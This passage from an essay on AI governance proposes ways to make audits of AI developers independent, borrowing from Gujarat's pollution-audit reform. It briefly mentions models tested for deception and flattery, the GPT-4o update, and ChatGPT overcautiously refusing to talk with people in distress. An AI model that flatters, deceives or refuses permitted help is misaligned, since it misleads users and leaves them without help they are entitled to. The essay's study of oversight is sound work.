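AI developers' current arrangements meet some of these conditions. METR has good access at Anthropic, but no regulator is obliged to act on what it finds, and the redactions prevent others from repeating its work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the executives it advises, who choose its members.

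The auditors that six companies are to hire under the White House agreement are a bigger concern. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the reform, when false reporting was widespread even though auditors were certified and could serve the same plant only for a limited time. A government could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign auditors from an approved pool. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few groups can evaluate frontier models and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting costs are high, so AI auditors could serve for several years, as long as the developer could not end the assignment early.

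Backchecks would work better for some AI rules than for others. A second evaluator can rerun a random sample of tests for deception or flattery and compare scores. A judgment about whether OpenAI should soften its rule on emotional reliance is much harder to repeat. For these decisions, the developer could at least ask two reviewers to write down their views separately before either sees the product team's case. OpenAI's Model Behavior team could not do this for the GPT-4o update because it tried the model after the A/B test results were in.

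A developer that required sign-off for every edit would probably collect many signatures given with little thought, as the hospitals did. OpenAI revises its models far more often than an outside reviewer could carefully examine them. It would make more sense to require approval only when a change weakens a safeguard, such as by moving a rule to a level where users can override it, or when a model does worse on a safety test than its predecessor. Someone other than the product team would have to decide which changes need approval, because the team could otherwise avoid review by calling a weaker rule a clarification.

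There is also a good argument against giving outsiders a veto. A reviewer who gains nothing from approving a change may lose nothing by refusing it, and would likely be blamed if an approved change went wrong. Such a reviewer might have kept ChatGPT refusing to talk to people in distress long after good clinical evidence supported listening to them. One compromise is to let executives overrule the reviewer, but only if they publish the objection and their reasons. Griffin's decision in 2006 came close to this and left a record that would have been very damaging if the shuttle had not come back.
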